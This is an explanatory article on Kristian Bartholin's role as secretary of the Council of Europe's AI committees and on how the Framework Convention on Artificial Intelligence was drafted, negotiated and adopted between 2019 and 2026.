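# Kristian Bartholin as secretary of the Council of Europe's committee on artificial intelligence

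## Who Kristian Bartholin is and what a committee secretary does

Kristian Bartholin is a Danish lawyer on the staff of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states based in Strasbourg. From 2022 until the winter of 2024–25 he was secretary of its Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), where governments negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. This treaty is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the Council of Europe adopted it on 17 May 2024. Bartholin was previously secretary of the CAI's predecessor, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which studied from 2019 to 2021 whether states should draft such a treaty and what it might contain. He now heads the Council of Europe's data protection unit.

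At the Council of Europe, a committee's secretary is the official who runs its office. He represents no government and has no vote, but many of the documents that governments argue over come from his office. How much this lets him shape a treaty depends on the committee's rules.

### The Council of Europe and its expert committees

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, although every EU country belongs to both. It had 47 members until March 2022, when it expelled Russia. It cannot pass laws for its members as the EU can. Instead, it makes law mainly through treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them. Its decision-making body is the Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers or, for most business, their deputies in Strasbourg.

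The ministers set up a committee of government experts to draft a treaty and give it a written mandate, called its terms of reference. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021) sets the rules for this. It took effect on 1 January 2022, so it applied to the CAI from the start, while CAHAI had worked under a 2011 resolution. The Secretary General, who heads the staff, presents the terms of reference, and the Committee of Ministers approves them. They must state the committee's tasks, completion date, membership and working methods, and the ministers also see its expected cost and staff numbers. No mandate may outlast the organisation's budget cycle, so a committee that needs more time has to go back to the ministers.

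Each member state appoints a representative "of the highest possible rank in the relevant field". A state may send several people, but they share one vote. Other participants have no vote. They may speak and propose text, but their proposals can go to a vote only if a member state sponsors them. The Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2022) lists 129 representatives on the first AI committee, of whom 47 represented member states. The rest came from 6 observer states, 24 other Council of Europe bodies, 9 international organisations, 26 internet companies and 17 human rights, civil society and academic organisations.

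To make a treaty, the committee goes through a first draft article by article, usually more than once, while delegations propose changes. When it has a text it can accept, it sends it to the Committee of Ministers for adoption. Each state then decides whether to sign and ratify the treaty.

The voting rules push such a committee towards consensus. Steering committees, which plan for a whole field, can decide by two-thirds of the votes cast. All other committees, including ad hoc ones, may vote only on procedure. On substance, they must make unanimous recommendations or, if that proves impossible, make a majority recommendation and set out the dissenting opinions. The ministers therefore see any objections that the majority overrode.

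### What the chair does and what the secretary does

The committee elects its own chair, who presides over the meetings and looks for compromises when delegations are stuck. The chair also settles doubts about the order in which proposals go to a vote, and the staff send out a written vote only on the chair's instruction. Gregor Strojin, an adviser to the president of Slovenia's Supreme Court, chaired CAHAI in 2021. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador from the Federal Office of Communications, chaired the CAI during the treaty negotiation.

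The resolution gives most of the preparatory work to the Secretary General, who delegates it to staff such as Bartholin. They draft the agenda in close consultation with the chair. Invitations and a preliminary agenda go out at least six weeks before a meeting, and the working documents at least 20 days before. The staff also prepare the documents the committee discusses, write the reports of its meetings, and keep members informed of related work elsewhere in the Council of Europe and in other international organisations.

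Along with other Council of Europe staff, the secretariat also advises on law, for instance on whether a proposed article fits with the treaties that member states have already signed. When the CAI met in January 2024, in the middle of the treaty negotiation, the Council of Europe's director of legal advice and public international law, Jörg Polakiewicz, attended with two colleagues, one of them the head of the Treaty Office. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2024) includes all three, as well as Bartholin's two immediate superiors, Patrick Penninckx and Hanne Juncher.

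A secretary's influence comes mostly from drafting. Whoever writes the text chooses its structure and default wording, and a delegation that wants something else has to argue for it. Between meetings, the staff turn conflicting comments into a revised draft, deciding whose points go in and how. This probably matters more in a committee that needs near-unanimity, because wording that nobody objects to is especially valuable there. Advice on timing and on what the ministers are likely to accept can also matter, though it is rarely recorded.

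However, the secretary cannot vote, admit an observer or alter the mandate, and governments can delete any sentence he has written. The committee adopts its agenda at the start of each meeting and can change it. Members can submit their own documents on the same terms as the staff.

A meeting in May 2025, after Bartholin had left the post, gives a fair picture of the routine. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025), delegations commented on a draft section of HUDERIA, the CAI's method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The committee then instructed the secretariat to prepare a revised proposal. For three other sections, the secretariat suggested an online workshop before the next meeting. This needed the states' agreement, and the committee accepted.

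All this happens in private because the resolution bars the public from committee meetings. The committees normally publish their reports and adopted texts, so outsiders can see what a committee decided, but they can seldom tell which official wrote a given clause.

### From asylum cases to counter-terrorism

Bartholin came to AI late in his career. The fullest public account of his career is the OECD's speaker biography, *Kristian Bartholin*. He took a master's degree in law at the University of Copenhagen in 1996 and joined the Danish Immigration Service the next year as a head of section dealing with asylum and international affairs. From 2000 to 2003 he held the same rank in the international divisions of the interior ministry and then the ministry for refugees, immigration and integration. He then spent four years at the European Commission, the EU's executive, as a seconded national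 expert, an official on loan from a member state.

He moved to the Council of Europe in 2007, first working in the secretariat of the Committee for the Prevention of Torture, whose members inspect prisons and other places of detention. In 2008 he went to the Criminal Law Division and became co-secretary of the European Committee on Crime Problems, through which governments work on criminal law. From 2012 to 2020 he was deputy head of the Counter-Terrorism Division and co-secretary of the counter-terrorism committee.

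Bartholin spent about twelve years as co-secretary of committees in which governments work out common legal texts, and that experience is most of what the AI job required. Nothing in his career suggests a technical background, but for technical knowledge the CAI's secretariat had consultants from the Alan Turing Institute, the British research centre for data science and AI.

### Secretary of two AI committees

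According to the biography, Bartholin worked in counter-terrorism until 2020 and at the CAI from 2022, but it doesn't cover 2021. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2021) for CAHAI's final plenary meeting, held by videoconference from 30 November to 2 December 2021, fills part of the gap. Its last page of names lists Bartholin as "Secretary of CAHAI". The same list includes Strojin as chair and Schneider only as a member of the Swiss delegation.

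Bartholin held the senior staff post in CAHAI by the end of November 2021, but it is unclear when he took it up. Other people staffed the committee in its early days. I4ADA, an institute concerned with digital accountability, introduced Clementina Barbaro as co-secretary of the "newly established" CAHAI. This and Bartholin's own biography suggest that he arrived between 2020 and the autumn of 2021. There is no good evidence that he took part in CAHAI's earlier work, including its feasibility study for a treaty.

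His closest colleagues were Louise Riondel, the co-secretary, and Vadim Pak, an administrator. At the Council of Europe, an administrator is a professional-grade official, not a clerk. The three were together at CAHAI's last meeting and at the CAI's meeting of January 2024. They were together again in November 2024, six months after the treaty's adoption, when a Council of Europe (2024) participants' list still showed Bartholin as secretary. A year later, the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2025) showed a different team.

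| Meeting | Secretary | Co-secretary | Administrators and legal advisers | Others in the secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAHAI, 30 November–2 December 2021 | Kristian Bartholin | Louise Riondel | Vadim Pak | Four assistants, one trainee |
| CAI, 23–26 January 2024 | Kristian Bartholin | Louise Riondel | Vadim Pak | Two assistants |
| CAI, 26–28 November 2024 | Kristian Bartholin | Louise Riondel | Vadim Pak | Albina Ovcearenco (head of the data protection unit), two assistants |
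| CAI, 3–5 November 2025 | Albina Ovcearenco | None | Vadim Pak, Daniel Pap | Two assistants |

The secretariat was small for a treaty negotiation. At the January 2024 meeting it had five people, two of them assistants. The United Kingdom alone registered 19, six of them with the job title "lawyer". Denmark and Italy each sent one person, and six member states sent nobody. A delegation like the British one did not need the secretariat's legal advice, but a government with one delegate or none presumably relied much more on the secretariat's papers.

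### The handover to Albina Ovcearenco

Bartholin's job as secretary of the CAI went with a permanent staff post as head of the Digital Development Unit, so the Council of Europe's dated staff charts show fairly closely when he left. The Council of Europe's *Directorate General Human Rights and Rule of Law (DGI)* (2024), a chart dated 1 September 2024, lists Bartholin at Digital Development and Albina Ovcearenco at Data Protection. In the Council of Europe's *Directorate General Human Rights and Rule of Law (DGI)* (2025), dated 1 February 2025, the two have swapped posts. Bartholin was still the CAI's secretary at its meeting of 26–28 November 2024, so the swap happened in the nine weeks or so between that meeting and the second chart.

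The charts give a date only for the change of units. The secretaryship of the committee very likely moved at the same time, but the change first appears in the CAI's own papers a little later. At the meeting of 14–15 May 2025, Matthias Kloth, the new head of the department, told members about several staff changes, including a new secretary, whom the report does not name. Ovcearenco has the title in the list for November 2025. By then the CAI also had a new chair, Mario Hernández Ramos, a Spanish professor of constitutional law who had been in his country's delegation since CAHAI.

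However, an event programme, *Kristian Bartholin*, still gives his CAI title beside a session on 15 May 2025, the second day of the meeting at which members heard about the new secretary. The organisers had probably not updated his profile, which they also used for a session in June 2024, when the title was correct.

Bartholin has stayed in data protection. *Directorate General Human Rights and Rule of Law (DGI)* (2026), a Council of Europe chart dated 1 June 2026, lists him as head of the data protection unit. Ovcearenco held that post in January 2024, when she represented at the CAI the committee responsible for Convention 108, the 1981 data protection treaty. Riondel has also left AI and appears in the same chart beside the Council for Penological Cooperation, which deals with prisons and probation. Of the three officials who served the CAI throughout the negotiation of the AI treaty,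 only Pak was still in its secretariat in November 2025, by then as senior legal adviser. A Council of Europe (2026) meeting report records that the CAI has since held its last meeting and that a new steering committee, CDNET, has taken over its work.

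## From the feasibility study to the first draft, 2019 to early 2023

On 17 May 2019, the Council of Europe's foreign ministers met in Helsinki and told their deputies to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. The deputies gave the job to CAHAI and approved its terms of reference on 11 September 2019, according to a Council of Europe (2019) paper for the organisation's human rights committee.

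Under the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), CAHAI had to complete a feasibility study and then produce the "potential elements" of a legal framework by 31 December 2021, consulting widely as it went. Its mandate did not include negotiation. The ministers budgeted for two plenary meetings a year and a secretariat of one professional post and half a support post. The committee first met from 18 to 20 November 2019, according to the Council of Europe.

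### The feasibility study

CAHAI adopted its feasibility study at an online meeting on 15–17 December 2020. More than 200 people took part, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020). The version sent to the ministers' deputies, the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2021), is dated 5 February 2021.

CAHAI accepted that AI did not operate in a legal vacuum, since human rights treaties apply whatever the technology. But it found several gaps:

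- The wording of existing rights is often too general to settle how they apply to AI. For instance, states could spell out the right to a fair trial as a right to examine and challenge any evidence that comes from an AI system.
- Existing law did not explicitly guarantee human oversight of AI systems, or their robustness and transparency. Other rights depend on these. Someone who cannot find out how a system reached a decision can hardly show that it discriminated.
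- People can go to court over a breach of their own rights, but there was little redress for damage to elections or democratic institutions.
- Developers lacked predictable rules, and differences between countries could hamper trade in AI products.

Neither voluntary ethics codes nor national laws filled these gaps. Two consultants compared 116 codes for CAHAI and found that the codes shared broad principles but differed sharply on practice. Thirty member states had an AI strategy or policy, but only four had adopted laws on specific AI systems.

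CAHAI then compared possible legal forms for a response. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would have been the strongest commitment, but it was poorly suited to detailed duties and would have sent technical cases to an overloaded court. Amending an existing treaty, such as the data protection convention, would have used regulators already in place. But each existing treaty covers only part of the problem, and states had finished modernising the data protection convention only in 2018.

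A new treaty could be either a convention or a framework convention. A convention would set out concrete rights and obligations, but CAHAI worried that an overly rigid text might deter states from signing or hold back useful research. A framework convention would lay down broad principles and let each state decide how to apply them, with more detailed protocols possible later. However, individuals could not rely on it until their own state had passed legislation. Non-binding recommendations were easier to adopt and revise, but CAHAI did not think they would be enough alone, because nobody could enforce them.

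In the end CAHAI favoured combining one binding treaty of general principles with separate instruments, binding or not, for particular sectors. It did not choose between a convention and a framework convention. That question was still open in January 2023, when the draft treaty had "framework" in square brackets, which usually mark points that negotiators have not settled.

### The elements of a treaty

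In 2021 CAHAI turned to what the treaty should contain. It split the work between a Policy Development Group and a Legal Frameworks Group, while a Consultations and Outreach Group sought outside views. At the online plenary of 26 February, which Strojin chaired, the committee asked the policy and legal groups to indicate, where they could, which elements suited a binding treaty (Council of Europe, *Abridged Meeting Report*, 2021). Schneider, a member of the bureau (the small group of government representatives that steers a committee between plenaries), presented a plan for the stakeholder consultation, which the committee adopted.

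At the same meeting the secretariat presented an analysis of an earlier survey of CAHAI's members and observers. The committee also agreed to the secretariat's proposed procedure for answering the ministers' requests for opinions. The secretariat would draft a reply and send it to the chair, and the members would then approve it in writing.

The consultation produced three volumes of responses, each more than 500 pages long. The committee discussed an analysis of the responses at its plenary of 5–7 July 2021 and told the policy and legal groups to take the results into account. The Legal Frameworks Group also asked the delegations six questions, and the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021) gives their answers.

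Delegations agreed that military matters in principle fell outside the organisation's remit and that there should be clear, common criteria for assessing risk. They preferred general rules on public administration, with the detail left to later instruments. There was no clear majority on regulating AI research, and the report suggests leaving research out of the treaty discussion.

Some delegations wanted to omit "dual use" systems, which have both civilian and military uses, because the two uses are hard to separate. Others feared that this would create a loophole. Delegations also remained divided on whether the treaty needed common rules on civil liability, and on whether it should protect democratic institutions directly or concentrate on human rights. Most supported the approach of HUDERIA, the risk assessment method that the Policy Development Group was drafting, although some wanted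 a more practical version.

The staff list for the July meeting names Bartholin and Clementina Barbaro as co-secretaries, so he had joined CAHAI by then. The secretariat prepared the meeting report, but it is not clear who drafted the groups' papers.

CAHAI held its last plenary from 30 November to 2 December 2021, a month before its mandate expired. Its final report to the Committee of Ministers was to set out the elements of a legal framework.

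### The CAI and the European Union

The CAI took over on 1 January 2022. The ministers instructed it to "establish an international negotiation process" and to produce a legal instrument by 15 November 2023. Its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), kept the feasibility study's idea of a general binding treaty with possible sectoral additions. They also required the result to be "conducive to innovation", a phrase missing from CAHAI's mandate. The secretariat's budget stayed at one and a half posts, though more people than that worked for both committees.

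Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, the United States, the EU and international organisations such as the OECD and UNESCO could take part without a vote. Twenty-one business, academic, professional and civil society organisations kept the observer status they had held in CAHAI. The presence of non-European states mattered because the treaty was meant for them too. The International Chamber of Commerce made this point to its members in *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022), comparing the plan with the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty. Russia, whose delegate had led CAHAI's consultation work, ceased to be a member of the Council of Europe before there was a draft to discuss.

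The EU held up the negotiation. It was still working on its own AI Act, and a treaty on the same subject might affect EU rules. The European Commission therefore wanted to negotiate for all 27 EU members, out of the Council of Europe's 46 member states, but it first needed their governments' authorisation. It requested this on 18 August 2022, seven weeks after the date on the zero draft, in its *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022).

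The civil liberties group Statewatch covered the dispute in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, drawing on reports by the news outlet Euractiv. Statewatch reported that the Commission wrote to EU governments in August telling them not to negotiate further, and that the EU wanted to finish the AI Act before the treaty.

The Commission's August text, which Insight EU reposted, listed CAI plenaries for 21–23 September and 23–25 November 2022. The September meeting went ahead, but ICC then told its members that the next one would be in January 2023. The CAI therefore held two plenaries in 2022, not the three it had budgeted for, probably because the EU did not yet have a negotiating mandate. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) shows that EU governments were still considering two options for the mandate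 on 7 October. They did not authorise the Commission to negotiate until November.

Eight civil society organisations criticised the EU's conduct at the September plenary, according to CADE's *Civil society organisations urge EU not to delay development*. Observers argued in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society responds to the Council of Europe Treaty on AI* that the treaty and the AI Act had different purposes, so one did not need to wait for the other.

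### The zero draft of 30 June 2022

The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) was a restricted document of 28 articles in five chapters, dated 30 June 2022 and labelled "Proposal by the Chair". The cover does not mention the secretariat. Schneider probably had help from the staff in writing a complete treaty text, but there is no direct evidence of who drafted it.

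Article 4 applied the treaty to AI systems throughout their lifecycle, in both the public and the private sector, except for systems used for national defence. Statewatch wrongly reported that the draft covered only the public sector.

Under Article 7, if an AI system made or substantially informed a decision affecting someone's rights or legal interests, the state had to ensure that the person knew about it and had a right to human review. People also had a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system instead of a human. Article 8 allowed states to restrict these rights by law where necessary and proportionate, for instance to protect national security.

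Article 14 went furthest. It banned public authorities outright from using AI with biometrics to identify people, categorise them or infer their emotions, and it also banned certain kinds of social scoring that determine access to essential services. Taken literally, the biometric ban would have covered passport gates that use face recognition, so it was never likely to be adopted in that form. For other systems that posed an unacceptable risk, Article 13 required states to make a ban or moratorium possible as a last resort. After the September plenary, ICC reported that the treaty might eventually lead to bans, but that the committee had not decided how.

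The zero draft went beyond what delegations had agreed in July 2021. Some of the duties in Article 5 covered AI research, on which there had been no majority.

### The revised draft of 6 January 2023

Delegations commented on the zero draft in writing and at the September plenary. Statewatch published a compilation of comments from governments, Council of Europe committees, companies and civil society groups. Switzerland asked for the draft to be made public. The United Kingdom, which was between administrations, sent only "initial official-level views" and did not join the delegations that wanted the treaty to cover the private sector.

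The CAI's bureau met online on 5 January 2023 to review a revised draft. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2023), the secretariat had prepared it from these comments. The bureau praised its quality and told the secretariat to send it to the full committee after some amendments. The finished text, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is dated 6 January and credits the work slightly differently, to the chair "with the support of the Secretariat".

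The two descriptions are compatible if the staff drafted the text and the chair took responsibility for it. This is the clearest evidence from the period that the secretariat drafted treaty language. Bartholin presumably oversaw the work, since he was secretary and spoke at the bureau meeting, but neither document names the individual drafters.

The revised draft was longer, with 38 articles in eight chapters. It dealt separately with public authorities and with AI in essential goods and services, such as health, housing and employment. In several places, however, the obligations were weaker:

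| Subject | Zero draft, 30 June 2022 | Revised draft, 6 January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Article 14 bans specific practices | Article 24 requires states to make bans possible where their own authorities consider them appropriate and necessary |
| Risk assessment | Article 11 requires a method that follows a model in the treaty's appendix | Article 24 requires states to give AI providers and users effective guidance |
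| Human review | Article 7 covers decisions affecting human rights, legal rights and interests | Article 20 covers decisions affecting human rights and fundamental freedoms |
| Research | Parts of Article 5 cover it | No obligation covers it expressly |

The change on bans was the largest. Under the revised Article 24, a state could have met its obligation without banning anything. The change on risk assessment partly reflected unfinished work, as the appendix to the zero draft had contained only the words "Under development". The committee kept working on HUDERIA separately. The bureau met in Venice on 4 November 2022 to examine a draft, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2022), and the method was on the agenda of the January plenary.

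That agenda still listed the revised draft as restricted. The committee put a draft on its webpage by its next plenary, on 1–3 February 2023, or soon afterwards, as the European Commission's *Negotiations for an international convention on AI proceed* (2023) confirms. Chambers' *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* also dates the revised draft's publication to February.

### The dispute over the drafting group

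At its plenary of 21–23 September 2022, the CAI moved the drafting of the convention into a smaller group "composed of potential Parties", meaning states and the EU (Council of Europe, 2022). The group would report to the plenary. It excluded civil society and business observers, though both could still attend plenaries. The dispute over this decision became public in January 2023.

Euractiv reported the exclusion on 17 January 2023, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Sara Jacobs. According to Statewatch's summary, the United States had asked for closed drafting so that countries' positions would not become public. Euractiv's anonymous sources alleged that the secretariat, under American pressure, had recorded the US proposal in the minutes as a decision, although the committee had not formally made one. The Council of Europe's supposed motive was to get the United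 States to sign the treaty.

The list of decisions does not disprove the allegation, since it is the secretariat's record, which the sources disputed. But a Council of Europe agenda for the January 2023 plenary ends with the committee adopting its list of decisions. If it did the same in September, delegations had a chance to object to the wording. The bureau also treated the matter as decided, so the committee probably approved the group, perhaps without much discussion. The allegation as Statewatch quotes it concerns the secretariat, which Bartholin ran, but names no official.

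At the bureau meeting of 5 January, Bartholin mentioned a letter from observer organisations that had reached the secretariat and the bureau's members the previous evening. After a detailed discussion, the bureau upheld the September decision on the group's composition and working methods. But it wanted the plenary to hear a full explanation of how the group would work, so that all participants could continue to contribute meaningfully, and it told the secretariat to add this to the agenda. It also asked the secretariat to explore streaming the group's sessions online, for the group's members only.

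The arrangement remained in place after the plenary of 11–13 January. The February plenary was due to discuss the drafting group's proposed changes to the final provisions, according to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

On 28 January seven organisations argued in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023) that democratic institutions need transparency to be legitimate and accountable. They cited a judgment that week by the EU's Court of Justice on the openness of committee meetings, but acknowledged that it did not bind the Council of Europe. They also asked the CAI to use CAHAI's paper on legal elements as its baseline, cover national security and prohibit AI systems that posed an unacceptable risk to human rights. The revised draft had just dropped the zero draft's list of prohibitions.

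Observers kept some access. After the January plenary, ICC promised its members in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023) that it would share the draft text as it developed, so it evidently expected to keep receiving it. But observers could no longer take part while states negotiated the wording, and a compromise between governments is hard to reopen once it reaches the plenary.

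## Negotiation, adoption and follow-up, 2023 to 2026

The negotiation began in earnest only in the spring of 2023, when the EU had its mandate and delegations had the revised draft. At a summit in Reykjavík that year, the member states' leaders promised to finish the treaty "as a priority", according to the Council of Europe.

All 46 member states took part in the negotiation, as did the EU and 11 states from outside the organisation. Five of the 11 were Latin American: Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. The other six were Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, the Holy See and the United States. This list comes from the official announcement of the treaty, reproduced in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that followed the negotiation as an observer. The Council of Europe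 also counts 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry among the participants. They could attend the plenaries but not the drafting group.

The fullest account of the negotiations is Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), from the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank. Hoxtell used interviews to reconstruct what each side wanted, and found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations, although neither had a vote.

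### The drafts of July and December 2023

The chair and the secretariat published a consolidated working draft on 7 July 2023. Companies' attendance at plenaries then fell considerably, apparently because they found little in the draft to worry them. Hoxtell explains that US firms did not expect the treaty to bring them new regulation, while firms in the EU would have to comply with the AI Act anyway.

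The CAI missed its original deadline of 15 November 2023. On 18 December, the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft containing the results of the second reading, which the committee used as the basis for the third and final reading. By then delegations had largely settled the treaty's purpose and its definition of an AI system, and both changed little in the final text. But they had not agreed which activities the treaty would cover, and most of the later chapters still had square brackets throughout.

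Several passages in the December draft are labelled "Proposal by the Secretariat", most with a note that the committee had asked for one. They deal mainly with procedure. For example, delegations had left competing phrases in the article on public consultation, and Bartholin's office proposed a single sentence, which became Article 19 of the treaty with small changes. The treaty also kept the office's wording on the membership of the Conference of the Parties, the body that will oversee the treaty. States dropped its proposal to give the EU as many votes in that body as the number of EU member states that are party to the treaty. The competing options on private companies do not have the label.

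The committee finished the text at its last negotiating session, from 11 to 14 March 2024.

### Private companies

The zero draft of 2022 applied the treaty to both public authorities and companies. Eighteen months later, this was only one of three options under consideration. The final wording that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted, in Article 3, differs from all three.

| Text | Public authorities | Private companies |
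|---|---|---|
| December 2023, option A | The treaty applies | The treaty applies on the same terms |
| December 2023, option B | The treaty applies, including to entities acting on their behalf | Each state takes "appropriate steps for the realisation" of the treaty |
| December 2023, option C | Each state takes all appropriate measures, including legislation, to ensure compliance | Each state takes steps to address risks and impacts "progressively" |
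| Final Article 3 | Each state applies the treaty, including to companies acting on their behalf | Each state addresses risks and impacts, and declares how it will do so |

Option C required the least of states regarding companies. A government that had started slowly could have argued that it was still complying, because it only had to make progress. The final text keeps a separate, looser duty for companies, as in options B and C, but drops the word "progressively". It also adds the declaration, which none of the December options contained.

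A state must make this declaration when it signs or ratifies. It can either apply Chapters II to VI, which hold nearly all the treaty's substantive obligations, to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. It can change its declaration at any time, but it cannot use either option to limit its existing human rights obligations.

This was a compromise between two positions on whether the treaty should cover companies by default. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, wanted it to cover public authorities and their contractors, and other companies only where a state chose to add them. The Commission wanted it to cover companies unless a state chose to exempt them. So by this stage even the Commission accepted that some states would leave companies out.

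Hoxtell attributes the American position to domestic constraints. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could do little about private companies under existing law. It could regulate federal agencies and their contractors, and it wanted the treaty to cover roughly the same group. The Commission argued that AI could harm people's rights whoever used it. It also wanted the treaty to match the AI Act, which covers both the public and private sectors.

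But the EU had less at stake than it implied. Its members would have to apply the AI Act regardless of the treaty, and many, including Germany, France and Spain, preferred a treaty with many signatories to a stricter one with few. The Commission gave way on the default in exchange for the compulsory declaration.

A state can decline to apply the treaty's detailed rules to companies, but it cannot lawfully ignore the risks they create. Hoxtell, who concludes that the American model prevailed, therefore overstates the exemption when describing the treaty at one point as excluding private-sector uses of AI.

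### What Norway and Ukraine would owe

Two signatories have already made different choices: Norway has declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private companies, while Ukraine has declared that it will take other appropriate measures. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces both declarations.

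Suppose that a private employer in each country uses an AI system to reject job applicants, and that the system may discriminate against women. If both states had ratified the treaty, Norway would have to:

- adopt or keep measures to ensure that the system respects the prohibition of discrimination (Article 10);
- make sure that there are records of how the system works and is used, and that rejected applicants can, where appropriate, get enough information to contest the decision (Article 14);
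- give applicants an effective way to complain to a public authority (Article 14);
- have rules for identifying and reducing the system's risks, including testing before first use where appropriate (Article 16).

Ukraine would also have to address the risk of discrimination, but it could choose the means. It could pass the same rules as Norway, or it could rely on its existing discrimination law and issue guidance to employers. In the second case, the treaty would not oblige it to give applicants information or a complaints procedure. It is unclear whether guidance alone would be enough. The measures must conform with the treaty's "object and purpose", and the Conference of the Parties can make recommendations on what that means.

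The two states would have the same duties if the employer were a ministry or a company recruiting for one. Within two years of joining, both would also have to report on what they had done about public and private uses of AI.

The gap between them is narrower than it appears from the declarations, because phrases such as "where appropriate" give Norway a good deal of discretion too. The EU has also chosen to apply Chapters II to VI to companies, but will do so through the AI Act. The other 18 states that signed have not yet made a declaration.

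### National security, defence and research

The Americans and Europeans swapped roles on national security, with US officials wanting the treaty to cover it. They expected the treaty to become a global standard and did not want a government that abuses human rights to join while exempting its security services. The Commission could not agree because EU governments had not authorised it to negotiate on the subject. Those governments had also insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act, arguing that EU law leaves it to the member states. The United States eventually gave way.

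Under Article 3, a state need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". This is looser than three of the four options in the December draft, which confined the exemption to "essential" interests and allowed it only "if" the activities complied with international law. The final text uses "with the understanding that" they comply. Under the "if" wording, a state that used AI for unlawful surveillance would arguably have lost the exemption. That is harder to argue under the final wording, though the state's other human rights treaties still apply.

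Hoxtell credits civil society with the reference to human rights law, but campaigners had asked for more. In September 2023 they urged governments either to leave national security out of the text or to mention it only as a ground for restricting rights, provided the restrictions were lawful, necessary and proportionate. The zero draft had taken the second approach.

National defence was less contentious. It is outside the treaty altogether, with no condition attached, in line with what delegations had agreed in 2021.

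Research caused only a minor dispute. Civil society groups wanted obligations to start at the design stage, while governments feared that rules on research would hold back innovation. One proposal in the December draft would have expressly included research in the treaty. The final text exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty could therefore cover a hospital that tries out an unreleased diagnostic system on real patients, but probably not a laboratory that trains the same system on old records.

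### Criticism of the text

Civil society groups objected most to the treatment of companies. They argued that most of the risks come from the private sector, and AlgorithmWatch warned that leaving companies out "would send a dangerous signal". The Council of Europe replied in its announcement that states needed a choice "because of the differences in legal systems around the world".

That is a fair reason for letting states choose their methods, but it explains less well why some should owe so much less than others. According to Hoxtell, American politics was the decisive obstacle. The concession did bring the United States to sign, but Hoxtell considers ratification under President Trump highly unlikely. The states that wanted a stricter rule may therefore have given it up for a signature with little legal effect.

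According to CAIDP, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, expressed concern about the draft's scope, clarity and lack of clear prohibitions as the last session opened on 11 March 2024. Schneider, the committee's chair, later defended the general wording, arguing that rules on AI had to be binding but flexible enough for states to fit into their own legal systems. Supporters also point to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which has stayed relevant for more than two decades because its drafters did not tie it to particular technologies.

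This defence is more convincing on clarity than on prohibitions. The zero draft banned some practices outright, and the revised draft required states to make bans possible. In December 2023 the text, still in brackets, required "mechanisms for a moratorium or ban". The final Article 16 requires a state only to "assess the need" for a ban or other measures, and only for uses that the state itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Council of Europe, in its summary of the treaty, presents this as the possibility of setting "red lines", but governments could already ban AI systems without a treaty.

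Observers also complained about the process. They had little time to comment on drafts, and often repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary so that delegations would notice them. Officials told Hoxtell that closed drafting was quicker and allowed franker discussion, because governments' positions had been leaking. They also said that civil society had influenced both the treaty and its explanatory report.

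Some evidence supports this. The revised draft had called only for states to give guidance on risk assessment, whereas Article 16 requires them to have measures for assessing and reducing risks. Hoxtell counts this as a success for civil society. But the treaty omits two articles that were in the December draft, one on protecting whistleblowers and one on preserving health and the environment. The preamble still mentions health and the environment, and Article 19 lists environmental implications among the matters for public consultation.

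### Adoption and signature

The Committee of Ministers sent the finished draft to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly on 20 March 2024. The Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, gives an opinion on a treaty but does not vote on its adoption. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member, proposed amendments. The Assembly issued its opinion, and the foreign ministers adopted the treaty at their annual session in Strasbourg on 17 May.

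The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024 at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention* lists the ten that signed that day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU.

### HUDERIA and the new committee

The CAI adopted HUDERIA in November 2024, the month of Bartholin's last recorded meeting as its secretary. HUDERIA is voluntary, whereas the treaty's zero draft would have required states to use such a method. Companies can also use it, as can states that have not signed the treaty. In June 2025, about 100 people from 30 countries attended a training course called the HUDERIA Academy.

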